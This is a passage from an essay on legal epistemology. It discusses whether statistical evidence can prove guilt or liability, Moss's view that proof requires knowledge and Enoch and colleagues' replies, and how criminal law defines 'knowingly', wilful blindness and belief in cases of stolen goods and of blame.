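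A sensitive finding can also be very likely to be wrong. Suppose Blue Bus owns only 10% of the buses, and the same eyewitness says that the bus was a Blue Bus. In 100 accidents, she would correctly identify seven of the roughly ten Blue Buses and mistake 27 of the other 90 buses for Blue Buses. She would therefore be right in only seven of the 34 cases in which she says "Blue Bus", or about 21%. The finding is still sensitive, because she would most probably have said something else if the bus had belonged to another company. A court that refused to look at market shares would believe her and probably be wrong.

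### Proof as knowledge

The philosopher Sarah Moss thinks that a court has proof of guilt only if it knows that the accused is guilty. The court can't know from the numbers that Jones was one of the attackers, just as you can't know from the odds that your ticket has lost. So it must acquit him, and would have to even if a thousand prisoners had been in the yard and only one had hidden.

One of Moss's arguments is that it would be very odd for a jury to announce, "He might be innocent, but we convict." If proof required only high probability, this should sound fine, since anyone who thinks a defendant is 96% likely to be guilty also thinks he might be innocent. If conviction requires knowledge, the oddness is easier to explain, because "We know he did it, but he might not have" also sounds wrong.

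Another argument starts from the difficulty of defining reasonable doubt. Courts routinely reject attempts to define it as a probability or a degree of confidence, according to a review of Moss's work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. Knowledge is also hard to define and differs from high probability. If proving guilt means giving the court knowledge that the defendant is guilty, Moss can explain why reasonable doubt is hard to define and why courts reject those definitions.

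This is fairly weak support, since many concepts are hard to define. Allen and Elliott-Smith (2026) offer a different explanation in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Doesn't Exist*. They think the standard exists only as something that emerges from the workings of a complex criminal justice system. If so, we shouldn't expect anyone to capture it in a sentence, whether or not juries need knowledge.

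What juries can sensibly say may also have a simpler explanation. Ho (2025), in *Should We Be Convicting People We Don't Believe to Be Guilty?*, asks why we should insist on knowledge when justified belief might be enough. Most of us would not want to convict someone we didn't believe to be guilty. A juror who thinks Jones is 96% likely to be guilty may not have settled the question, and so may not believe outright that he did it. That could explain the juror's reluctance to convict without appealing to knowledge.

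Justified belief also fits honest mistakes better. *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?* (Enoch, Fisher and Spectre, 2021) describes a conscientious juror who votes to convict and later learns from new evidence that the accused was innocent. The juror could reasonably say that the prosecution had proved its case beyond reasonable doubt, but that the evidence turned out to be misleading. On Moss's account this can't be true, because nobody can know a falsehood. Moss could answer that the jury broke the rule but had an excellent excuse, much as Hawthorne and Stanley could say about the guard with the stopped clock. That answer is consistent, but it's strange to say that jurors broke the rule when they did exactly what the judge asked.

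The bus case is also a problem for Moss. Nobody would say that a court knows whose bus it was on the word of a witness who is wrong three times in ten. Moss therefore holds that people can know probabilities, and that a civil court needs to know only that the claim is probably true. But then the market share seems to be enough, since anyone who has seen the figures seems to know that it was probably a Blue Bus. To block this, Moss can appeal to a moral rule she defends, that we must consider whether a person might be an exception to what is generally true of people like them. Chiao objects that it isn't clear whether a belief about the accident is about a person (the driver) or only about a bus.

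A court also seems able to apply the rule without the concept of knowledge. If we owe it to Jones to consider that he might be the one who hid, a court can do that without also asking whether considering it takes away the court's knowledge.

### A legal system for your children

Enoch and colleagues can accept that statistics don't give a court knowledge. They ask why the law should care. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

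1. Suppose you have to choose the criminal justice system that your children will live under.
2. Courts in System A convict only when they know, or think they know, that the accused is guilty. Courts in System B have less impressive grounds for their verdicts, but they convict fewer innocent people.
3. You should choose System B, because it is less likely to convict your children of something they didn't do.
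4. So it is wrong to accept even one more false conviction for the sake of knowledge.
5. If knowledge mattered to the law for its own sake, it would be worth some loss of accuracy.
6. So knowledge doesn't matter to the law for its own sake.

They call the preference for System A "knowledge fetishism". The 2021 paper extends the charge to justification, certainty and every other merit a belief can have besides truth. As *The Foundations of Criminal Law* explains, the extended charge threatens the growing field of legal epistemology, since many philosophers in it seem willing to accept somewhat less reliable verdicts if those verdicts have one of these other merits.

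Enoch and colleagues accept that courts might make fewer mistakes if they aimed at knowledge. They compare this to a lecturer who has a good reason to be entertaining because it helps students learn. If that is the only reason, the lecturer shouldn't sacrifice any learning to be more entertaining. In the same way, courts should aim at knowledge if doing so makes them more accurate, but only for that reason. Enoch and colleagues also ask why people who want courts to know don't want them to know that they know, which would be an even higher standard. Presumably that standard wouldn't be worth what courts would have to give up to meet it, and Enoch and colleagues think the same about knowledge.

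Enoch and colleagues admit that step 5 is too strong. If two legal systems were equally accurate and otherwise equally good, someone could still prefer the one whose courts had more knowledge. Knowledge would then matter for its own sake, but only enough to break ties. A state might also spend money on training that gave its courts more knowledge without making them more accurate, which would mean valuing knowledge above some other uses of the money but still below accuracy. Enoch and colleagues have no argument against either view, but they find both unexciting. Moss wants knowledge to determine whether Jones goes to prison, and neither view gives her that.

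### Trying to know

Moss responds to the choice between the two systems by arguing that knowledge is factive, meaning that people can know only what is true. A court that convicts only when it knows the defendant is guilty therefore never convicts an innocent person, and System B can't produce fewer false convictions than that. Requiring knowledge may let more guilty people go free, but the criminal law already treats false convictions as worse than false acquittals.

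Enoch and colleagues answer that nobody can design a system in which courts always know. Designers can only tell courts to convict when they know the defendant is guilty, and the courts will then try to know this. But people who try to know something sometimes end up sure of a falsehood. How often this would happen depends on how jurors behave, and we can't work it out by thinking about what knowledge is.

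In Wu's experiments, most people who read the high-stakes stories said that the character knew, even though the evidence in the bank story was thin. If jurors use "know" this freely, they might convict more innocent people when told to convict if they know the defendant is guilty than when told to convict if they have no reasonable doubt. Jurors might be more careful at a murder trial, but it would be rash to assume so.

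However, the choice between Systems A and B is less like the prison yard than it first appears. Suppose the law required both a high probability of guilt and knowledge of it. As long as the knowledge requirement didn't affect how jurors judged the probabilities, they would convict only some of the people they would have convicted on probability alone, so they couldn't convict more innocent people, however bad they were at telling what they knew. In the yard, a court that requires knowledge acquits all 25 prisoners, while one that requires only a high probability convicts them all, including the one who hid. A parent who cared only about false convictions would choose the court that requires knowledge.

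Enoch and colleagues think that the 24 false acquittals matter too. Punishment causes a great deal of suffering, including to prisoners' families, and it uses money that could do good elsewhere. A state can justify this only if convicting guilty people achieves something very important, such as preventing murders. If it does, each false acquittal is a serious loss. They ask how many more murders and rapes anyone would accept just so that the courts' findings counted as knowledge.

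It is hard to name a number. But someone who wants to acquit Jones could say they accept the drawbacks of acquittal to protect the innocent prisoner, not for the sake of knowledge. They would then have to explain why they would allow a conviction on the word of a witness who is right 96% of the time, since that puts an innocent person at the same risk.

### The gatecrasher's calculation

Enoch and colleagues still think courts should be cautious about statistical evidence, but for a different reason. They adapt it from Chris Sanchirico's explanation of why criminal courts usually ignore a defendant's bad character until after a conviction. The threat of punishment gives people a reason to obey the law only if obeying it makes punishment less likely.

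In their example, 1,000 people attend an event at a stadium, and only ten have bought tickets. John is deciding whether to buy a ticket or climb the fence. If he climbs the fence, 99% of the people inside will be gatecrashers, and if he buys a ticket, 98.9% will be, so a court that convicts on statistics will convict him either way.

Suppose that a ticket costs £20 and the fine for gatecrashing is £500. If John buys a ticket, he loses £520, because the court fines him anyway. If he climbs the fence, he loses only £500. Now suppose that the court convicts only on individual evidence, such as a video, which leads it to convict half of all gatecrashers and one in 100 ticket-holders. Buying a ticket will now cost John £25 on average, while climbing the fence will cost him £250. In general, the fine gives him enough reason to pay if

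(chance of conviction if he climbs − chance of conviction if he buys) × fine > price of a ticket.

When the court relies on statistics alone, John is equally likely to be convicted whether or not he pays, so raising the fine won't give him more reason to pay. The same is true if nearly everyone in the stadium has paid, because the court will then acquit him whatever he does.

Before the event, John wants to know whether it is true that "if I buy a ticket, they won't convict me". At the trial, the court can ask whether it would have acquitted him if he had bought one. This question is about whether the verdict is sensitive to what John did, and the court can ask it without using the word "know". So Enoch and colleagues think that the law has a good reason to care about sensitivity, and that this reason has nothing to do with knowledge, even if knowledge also requires sensitivity.

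This also explains why courts can accept DNA evidence, even though experts present it with statistics about how rare a DNA profile is. If the accused had not been at the scene, the police would most probably not have found his DNA there. And a would-be burglar has no reason to expect a match if he doesn't break in. Writing for lawyers, Enoch and Fisher develop this combination of sensitivity and incentives in *Sense and "Sensitivity"*.

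The argument works better for the stadium than for most crimes, though even there John could keep his ticket and show it to the court. Someone planning a burglary usually knows that if he stays at home there will be no burglary, and so no statistics to use against him. The argument also seems to count against evidence of motive. A man who stands to inherit a fortune can't remove his motive by deciding not to kill his uncle, but few people object when a court hears about the will. Enoch and colleagues mention both difficulties. Chiao adds that many people don't know what evidence courts accept, and that most have moral reasons not to attack a guard, whatever a court might do to them.

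Suppose that whenever nobody could identify the bus that caused an accident, courts held the company with most of the market liable. Blue Bus would pay for all of these accidents and its competitors for none. Blue Bus would still save money by preventing accidents, but its competitors would save nothing in these cases by driving more carefully. If each company instead paid damages in proportion to its market share, they would all have some reason to take care. So incentives may count against using statistics to choose a single liable company, but in favour of using them to divide the damages.

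Enoch and colleagues accept that incentives sometimes give courts no good reason to distrust statistics. They would let courts use statistics in those cases, even if the verdict still felt wrong.

### What a juror should think about

People who design a legal system can compare how many mistakes different rules would produce, but someone deciding a single case may be unable to think this way. Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, told Enoch and colleagues that he didn't think about probabilities at all when he judged a case. He looked for certainty, and would acquit if he was convinced only that the accused was 90% likely to be guilty.

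In their 2021 paper, Enoch and colleagues suggest that Barak's attitude may be right even if their own argument is correct. They take the idea from the philosopher John Rawls. The people who write baseball's rules should consider whether spectators will enjoy the game and whether it will make money, but the umpire should just call each pitch as he sees it. The game would suffer if he thought about television ratings. Similarly, a legal system's designers should give knowledge no weight against accuracy, but it may be best if jurors refuse to convict unless they know that the accused is guilty.

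This works only if something goes wrong when jurors think like designers. Perhaps the public would lose trust in them, but Enoch and colleagues admit that someone still has to show this. The two ways of thinking are also hard to keep apart. If a judge tells the jury not to convict unless they know, the instruction is part of the system, so its designers either care about knowledge after all or are pretending to. The designers could avoid this by deciding what evidence jurors may hear and leaving them to judge it in their own way. But then a concern for knowledge can't be what justifies keeping statistics from the jury, because the designers made that decision for other reasons.

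Dividing the work between designers and jurors helps explain an example from Pardo. Police officers plant drugs in a motorist's car, and a court convicts him of possession based on the planted drugs and the officers' testimony. He also has drugs of his own in the car, which nobody finds. The verdict is true, and the court has good reason to believe the officers, but it does not know that he had drugs. Most people would agree that something has gone wrong. The jurors couldn't have done better, since they had no sign that the officers were lying. But the system's designers have an excellent reason to overturn such convictions, because doing so discourages the police from planting evidence.

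That reason disappears if we replace the dishonest officers with an honest laboratory. Suppose the laboratory mistakenly tests somebody else's sample and finds heroin, and the motorist's own untested sample also contains heroin. When the mistake is discovered, the court can order a test of the right sample. If that test finds heroin, the conviction can stand. If the laboratory has lost the sample, the court no longer has good evidence against the motorist and should overturn the conviction. The court can uphold or overturn the conviction without deciding whether the original court knew.

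### Verdicts that can't wait

Lewis Ross argued in 2021 that what individuals should believe is a poor guide to what courts should do. An individual who has only statistics can stop at "he probably did it", but a criminal court must convict or acquit, and either can do great harm. So Ross thinks courts may sometimes rely on statistics alone, even if the same statistics wouldn't entitle an individual to an outright belief. Enoch and colleagues note that if Ross is right, even the conscientious juror needn't be guided by knowledge.

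Ross has also asked what to say when several kinds of statistics point to the same person. Suppose again that 990 of the 1,000 people in the stadium are gatecrashers, so the odds that John is one of them are 99 to 1. Records from earlier events show that people of his age are ten times as common among gatecrashers as among ticket-holders, and so are people from his part of town. If these facts are independent, the odds rise to 9,900 to 1. Three more such facts would raise them to almost ten million to one.

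The verdict would be no more sensitive than before, because John would have had the same age and address if he had bought a ticket. Yet as the odds grow, it becomes harder to believe that the court must acquit him. This is also awkward for the argument from incentives, since John can't change any of these facts by paying. *Evidence, Risk, and Proof Paradoxes* considers several theories of what is wrong with statistical evidence, finds that none meets all the requirements, and suggests that philosophers look to values instead.

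Real courts are less consistent than the puzzle suggests. In 1980 a Michigan court ruled against the rental company Hertz over damage caused by a yellow truck with a Hertz logo, on evidence that Hertz owned 90% of such trucks. People also sometimes complain that a court did not rely on statistics. Chiao gives the example of Warren McCleskey, who argued in 1987 that Georgia's death penalty was racially biased, because people who killed white victims were far more likely to receive it than people who killed black victims. The US Supreme Court ruled against him by five votes to four, holding that even if the figures were sound, they didn't show that anyone had discriminated against him in particular.

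Chiao extends the dispute to algorithms that advise judges or might one day replace them. These programs assess a person by comparing them with many others, so anyone who objects to convicting Jones on the basis of what the other prisoners did has a reason to object to the programs too, however fair and accurate they become. Chiao isn't persuaded, because a judge who refuses bail on the grounds that the accused has no job is also generalising from other people, often without having checked that the generalisation is true. Chiao would rather judge a method by how many mistakes it makes over many cases. But bail is an easy example, because the judge is asking how likely someone is to abscond or offend, which can be estimated directly from statistics. It would be harder to accept a program that decided whether Jones had attacked the guard, because it would be right about 24 of the 25 prisoners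 without having done anything to find out which of them had hidden.

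## Punishing and blaming: what the wrongdoer knew

After a court has found out which prisoners attacked the guard, it may still have to decide what was in their minds. Many crimes require both an act and a state of mind, and the law often defines the state of mind using the word "knowingly". Whether someone goes to prison can therefore depend on what the court decides they knew.

### Four foremen

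The *Model Penal Code*, a set of model criminal laws from the American Law Institute that several US states have drawn on, distinguishes four states of mind. Suppose four foremen at different demolition sites each knock down a wall and kill a man sleeping behind it.

The first foreman wanted the man dead, so he killed him purposely. The second had nothing against the man but was aware that the wall was practically certain to kill him, and went ahead because the job was late. He acted knowingly. The third was aware that people often slept there and consciously ignored the risk, so he was reckless. The fourth never thought about it, although any reasonable foreman would have, so he was negligent. A legislature can make each of these a different grade of offence. If an offence's definition doesn't mention a state of mind, the Code requires at least recklessness, so the fourth foreman isn't guilty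 of it.

A man died in all four cases, so the grading must depend on something about the foremen. One reason for grading is that the foremen differ in blame. The second accepted a man's death in order to finish on time, the third chose to risk one, and the fourth made no choice about it. Another reason is deterrence. The threat of prison might stop a foreman who is thinking about the man behind the wall. If he isn't thinking about the man, the threat can affect him only by making foremen in general more careful. Both reasons depend on what the foreman thought would happen and how likely he thought it was, but not obviously on whether he had knowledge in the philosophers' sense.

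### Knowing that something is very likely

A dealer learns that nineteen of the twenty crates in a yard contain stolen tools. He buys one at random, not caring whether its tools are stolen, and it is one of the nineteen. Most philosophers would deny that he knew the tools were stolen, just as they deny that people can know a lottery ticket will lose from the odds alone. But under section 2.02(7) of the *Model Penal Code*, someone knows a fact if they are "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless they actually believe it isn't so. The dealer thought it 95% likely that the tools were stolen, so he probably counts as knowing. Delaware Code's *Knowledge of high probability* (2025) contains almost the same rule.

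In 1976 a federal appeal court gave two justifications for the rule, in a passage that the legal website Alexi reproduces. The first is that people ordinarily say they know things they aren't absolutely certain of. That is true, but it doesn't follow that a high probability is enough, as the lottery shows. The second is that people who deliberately stay ignorant are as culpable as people who know. This is more persuasive, and something similar applies to the dealer. He was prepared to buy stolen tools, and being certain that they were stolen would hardly have made his choice worse.

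The dealer can have knowledge based on 19 crates out of 20, even though 24 prisoners out of 25 isn't enough to prove that Jones attacked the guard, because the court needs to find out what Jones did, while the dealer only had to decide whether to buy. A court judging the dealer also needs ordinary evidence that he had heard about the 19 crates.

A paper from the North Dakota Legislature compares several states' versions of the rule. Montana's leaves out the exception for people who believe the fact isn't so, and in Wisconsin "know" requires only that the person believes the fact exists. Missouri's legislators copied the Code's definition of "knowingly" but left out the rule about high probability. According to Lexplug's *State v. Nations*, a Missouri court concluded that awareness of a high probability shows only recklessness. The dealer could therefore count as knowing that his crate was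 stolen under Delaware law but not under Missouri law.

### Taking care not to find out

In the 1990s the Hong Kong company Pentalpha wanted to make deep fryers for the American market. It bought a fryer made by the French firm SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. SEB had an American patent, but the fryer, sold in Hong Kong, carried no American patent markings. Pentalpha then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him what it had copied, and he didn't find SEB's patent.

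SEB sued Pentalpha for encouraging retailers to infringe its patent, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). The Court held that Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that the sales infringed a patent, but that wilful blindness would do instead. Someone is wilfully blind to a fact if they:

1. believe there is a high probability that it exists; and
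2. take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The Court thought a jury could easily find both in Pentalpha's case, because it saw no reason to withhold information from the lawyer except to be able to deny knowledge later.

A philosopher would have a good case that Pentalpha didn't know about the patent, because Pentalpha had made sure that nobody told it. The law has reason not to accept this as a defence, since doing so would encourage every company that copied a product to hire a lawyer and not tell him about the copying.

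Justice Kennedy dissented, writing that "willful blindness is not knowledge" and that judges shouldn't stretch a law by analogy. He also doubted that willful blindness is always as bad as knowledge. A lawyer who knowingly helps a witness to lie may be worse than one who avoids finding out whether a client is lying. Kennedy is surely right about the meaning of "knowledge". His example is also good, because a defence lawyer can have respectable reasons for not asking, though it is harder to think of such a reason in Pentalpha's case.

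English courts have disagreed about this too. In *Atwal v Massey* (1971), the judges said that a buyer who suspected that goods were stolen and deliberately shut his eyes could be guilty of handling them (report published by the Post Office Horizon Inquiry, 2026). But LawTeacher's *R v Moys* describes a later case in which the court quashed a conviction because the trial judge had told the jury that strongly suspecting goods were stolen and shutting one's eyes amounted to belief. The jury could treat this only as evidence that the defendant knew or believed the goods were stolen.

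### "Knew or should have known"

The phrase "knew or should have known" covers both people who knew something and people who didn't know it because they were careless. Laws that use this sort of standard are meant to make people ask questions. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Receiving stolen property* (2013), it is enough that a buyer had "reasonable cause to believe" that the goods came from a theft. The judges in *Atwal v Massey* rejected such a standard for England, holding that it wasn't enough that a reasonable man would have asked about the kettle in that case.

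The table applies these standards to four dealers, all of whom buy a crate that is in fact stolen.

| Dealer | Most philosophers | Missouri (*Nations*) | *Global-Tech* | *Model Penal Code* | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watched the theft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Picks one of the twenty crates | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Thinks it very probably stolen and stops the seller explaining | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
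| Never wonders, though the price is absurd | No | No | No | No | Yes |

In New York, by contrast, courts presume under the Penal Law's *Criminal possession of stolen property* that a dealer who bought stolen goods without making reasonable inquiries about the seller knew they were stolen. This may be a sensible way to treat dealers, but it carries the risk Davis described, because someone who reads that a dealer "knew" may picture a dealer who was involved in the theft. The phrase "knew or should have known" would be less misleading, though it is clumsier.

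### The wrong crate

Ines deals in second-hand tools. A driver offers her a crate, number 4417, and she asks a friend at an insurance company to look it up. The friend shows her a police report about a crate stolen from a warehouse. Ines concludes that the driver's crate is stolen and buys it anyway. But the friend misread a digit, and the report is about crate 4477. Crate 4417 was also stolen, but by different thieves, and its owner hasn't noticed yet.

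Ines has a justified true belief that her crate is stolen, but this is a Gettier case, so she doesn't know it. Rosa, another dealer, does exactly the same with a different crate, but her friend reads the number correctly, so Rosa knows that her crate is stolen.

Ines is no less culpable than Rosa, since they differ only in how well their friends read a number. They had equally good reason to think they were buying someone else's property, they made the same choice, and each now has a crate that belongs to somebody else. The same threat of punishment would have deterred them both. If Ines told a court that her evidence concerned the wrong crate, the court would be right to disregard this.

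Courts would convict her under most of the laws above. The jury instructions in New Jersey Courts' *Receiving Stolen Property* (2005) require that the goods were stolen and that the defendant knew this or believed it more likely than not. England's law on *Handling stolen goods* covers anyone who acts dishonestly "knowing or believing" that they are stolen. Parliament added "believing" because people had escaped conviction under an earlier law that required knowledge.

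The *Model Penal Code* would cover Ines even if an offence required knowledge and didn't mention belief. Under the Code, someone acts purposely with respect to a circumstance if they are aware of it, or if they believe or hope that it exists, and acting purposely is enough when an offence requires acting knowingly. So a dealer who merely hoped that a crate was stolen could meet a requirement of knowledge.

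Now suppose Ines has no report, only a silly conviction that everything sold from a white van is stolen, and this time she is right. She still chose to buy what she took to be stolen goods. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* mentions a plausible argument from Gideon Rosen that if people believe they are doing wrong, lacking knowledge or even justified true belief that it is wrong doesn't excuse them. The same seems true of Ines's belief that the crate is stolen. An English court might hesitate, since LawTeacher's *R v Hall* reports that believing goods to be stolen means realising that there is no other reasonable conclusion. But that test helps separate belief from mere suspicion, and Ines has no doubts.

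This is awkward for Grimmelmann, who wants to replace questions about knowledge with "What are we justified in believing?" His question is useful for assessing excuses. If Ines had relied on an excellent forged receipt, it would matter a great deal that she was justified in thinking the crate was honestly acquired. The question is less useful for assessing accusations, because an unjustified belief that the crate is stolen doesn't excuse her.

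Laws differ on what happens if the crate isn't stolen. A New Jersey jury would have to acquit Ines of receiving stolen property. But in an opinion from the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (1995), a judge quoted an official comment on the *Model Penal Code* that the property need not have been stolen. LCCSA's *Anderton v Ryan* (1985) records that Britain's highest court required proof of theft even for an attempt to handle stolen goods, and that a 1986 decision overruled it. The disagreement is about whether to punish people for their choices alone or also for the harm they do. The truth of Ines's belief matters to the harm, because no owner has lost the crate if it isn't stolen.

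The parts of "she knew" that matter for punishing Ines, then, are her belief, which bears on her choice, and its truth, which bears on the harm. The absence of luck bears on neither. The same reasoning applies to Otto and Petra, the two guards who copied the time from clocks they thought had stopped. If Otto is more to blame, that is probably because his clock really had stopped, not because he knew it had.

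Someone who thinks people should act only on what they know could reply that Ines and Rosa broke the same rule, since neither knew that her crate was not stolen. But a buyer with a forged receipt for a stolen crate breaks that rule too. Whether the buyer has an excuse depends on what the buyer believed and why, as with the two guards whose clocks had stopped.

### "You knew he was so sensitive now!"

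Blame outside the courts works in much the same way. Enoch and colleagues imagine someone who has used a hurtful tone with a cousin and hears the complaint "You knew he was so sensitive now!" They think no fine point about knowledge could answer it. Suppose the person had heard about the cousin's divorce from an aunt. She was thinking of a different nephew, who was also getting divorced. Replying "Strictly speaking, I only had a justified true belief" would make things worse.

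Enoch and colleagues accept that ignorance can sometimes reduce blame. "I didn't know" is a good excuse for someone who had never heard about the divorce. It works because people normally say it when they had no idea, and it fails when they had reached a correct belief in an unusual way. So the example doesn't show that it is pointless for people who make such accusations to say "knew". They are pointing out that the speaker had the information and used that tone anyway.

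### Whether the person who blames has to know

The person doing the blaming may need knowledge even if the wrongdoer doesn't. Kelp (2019), in *The Knowledge Norm of Blaming*, proposes that people must blame someone for an action only if they know that it was wrong for that person to do it. He offers three pieces of evidence:

1. If 999 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo climbed the fence, we still can't blame a particular spectator for climbing it on that basis alone.
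2. "I blame you for climbing the fence, but I don't know that it was wrong of you" sounds paradoxical.
3. People can challenge blame by asking "How do you know?"

Philosophers have used parallel evidence to argue that people should assert only what they know. Kelp claims only that if the evidence supports that rule, it supports his as well, and he notes that the rule about assertion is hotly disputed.

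The paradoxical sentence is weak evidence, because someone who admits they don't know usually has doubts, and blaming somebody despite serious doubts would be odd on almost any view. The rodeo case is better evidence. Defenders of the rival rule that we may blame people whenever we reasonably believe they did wrong have to explain why odds of 999 to 1 don't make the belief reasonable.

Enoch and Spectre discuss a similar case in *Statistical Resentment* (2021). You work in an office where almost everyone speaks ill of their colleagues behind their backs. It would be ridiculous to resent a particular colleague for this on the basis of the statistics alone, but you could resent him if a reliable friend told you they had heard him do it. The obvious explanation is that you can know he did it from your friend's word but not from the statistics.

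Enoch and Spectre reject this explanation. They point out that people have good beliefs based only on statistics. You probably believe that none of your close friends has the same four-digit PIN as you. If you have ten such friends and everyone's PIN is random, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that you are wrong, which is higher than the chance of winning many lotteries. Enoch and Spectre think your belief is justified and may even be knowledge.

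Their other examples extend the problem to resentment and praise. Even if you know from statistics that your colleague has probably spoken ill of you, that seems an improper basis for resentment. Similarly, nobody should admire a particular philosopher's courage just because most philosophers are brave. A doctor, however, should use statistics to diagnose a patient, and would be negligent not to.

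They think their clearest counterexample is resentment in advance. You can know someone well enough to know that they will speak ill of you next week, but you can't resent them for it yet. This shows that knowledge isn't enough for resentment, but Kelp says only that blame requires it. He could keep his rule and add that the person must already have done the thing. The example does refute the stronger claim that a lack of knowledge explains everything that is wrong in these cases.

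Enoch and Spectre don't have a complete explanation. One suggestion is that you usually know enough about a colleague, from how he talks about people and how he has treated you, that the office average adds nothing. But this doesn't cover strangers, since the average may be all you know about them. They conclude that the true account may be rather messy.

A case like Ines's counts against Kelp's rule. You hear a voice insulting you in the next room and take it for Paul's. It was a visitor's, but Paul had said the same things that morning. You don't know that Paul spoke ill of you, so on Kelp's rule you shouldn't blame him, though you have a good excuse if you do. If Paul then admits what he said that morning, he is in no position to demand an apology. He would have a much better complaint if you had blamed him because of the office average, since you would then have blamed him even if he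 had said nothing. He can reasonably ask that you have evidence about what he did, and "How do you know?" is a good way to ask for it.

### How much a legal definition can show

Lawmakers decided whom they wanted to punish and adjusted the meaning of "know" to fit, and none of their adjustments depends on a solution to Gettier's problem. We can't learn what knowledge is from these legal definitions, just as we can't learn what fish are from a law that defines "fish" to include lobsters. The definitions do show that punishment doesn't need the philosophers' concept of knowledge, though others may still have a use for it.

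They might not even show that much, because the *Model Penal Code* defines "knowingly" using the word "aware". If being aware of something means knowing it, the Code has only replaced one word with another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many writers on responsibility treat awareness as true belief, and the case of Ines suggests that these writers are right, at least about blame. The court can then ask whether Ines believed that the crate was stolen, and whether it was, without using "know" or any near-synonym.

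Kennedy's dissent shows how the ordinary concept is still useful here. People have to be able to tell in advance what a law forbids, and most of them will never read section 2.02(7). If a law punishes those who "know" that goods are stolen, they will take the word in its ordinary sense, so courts have good reason not to move far from that sense without telling people. Keeping to it protects the dealer who never wondered about the price, but it gives Ines no protection worth having, because nobody buys a stolen crate hoping that the police report is about a different one.
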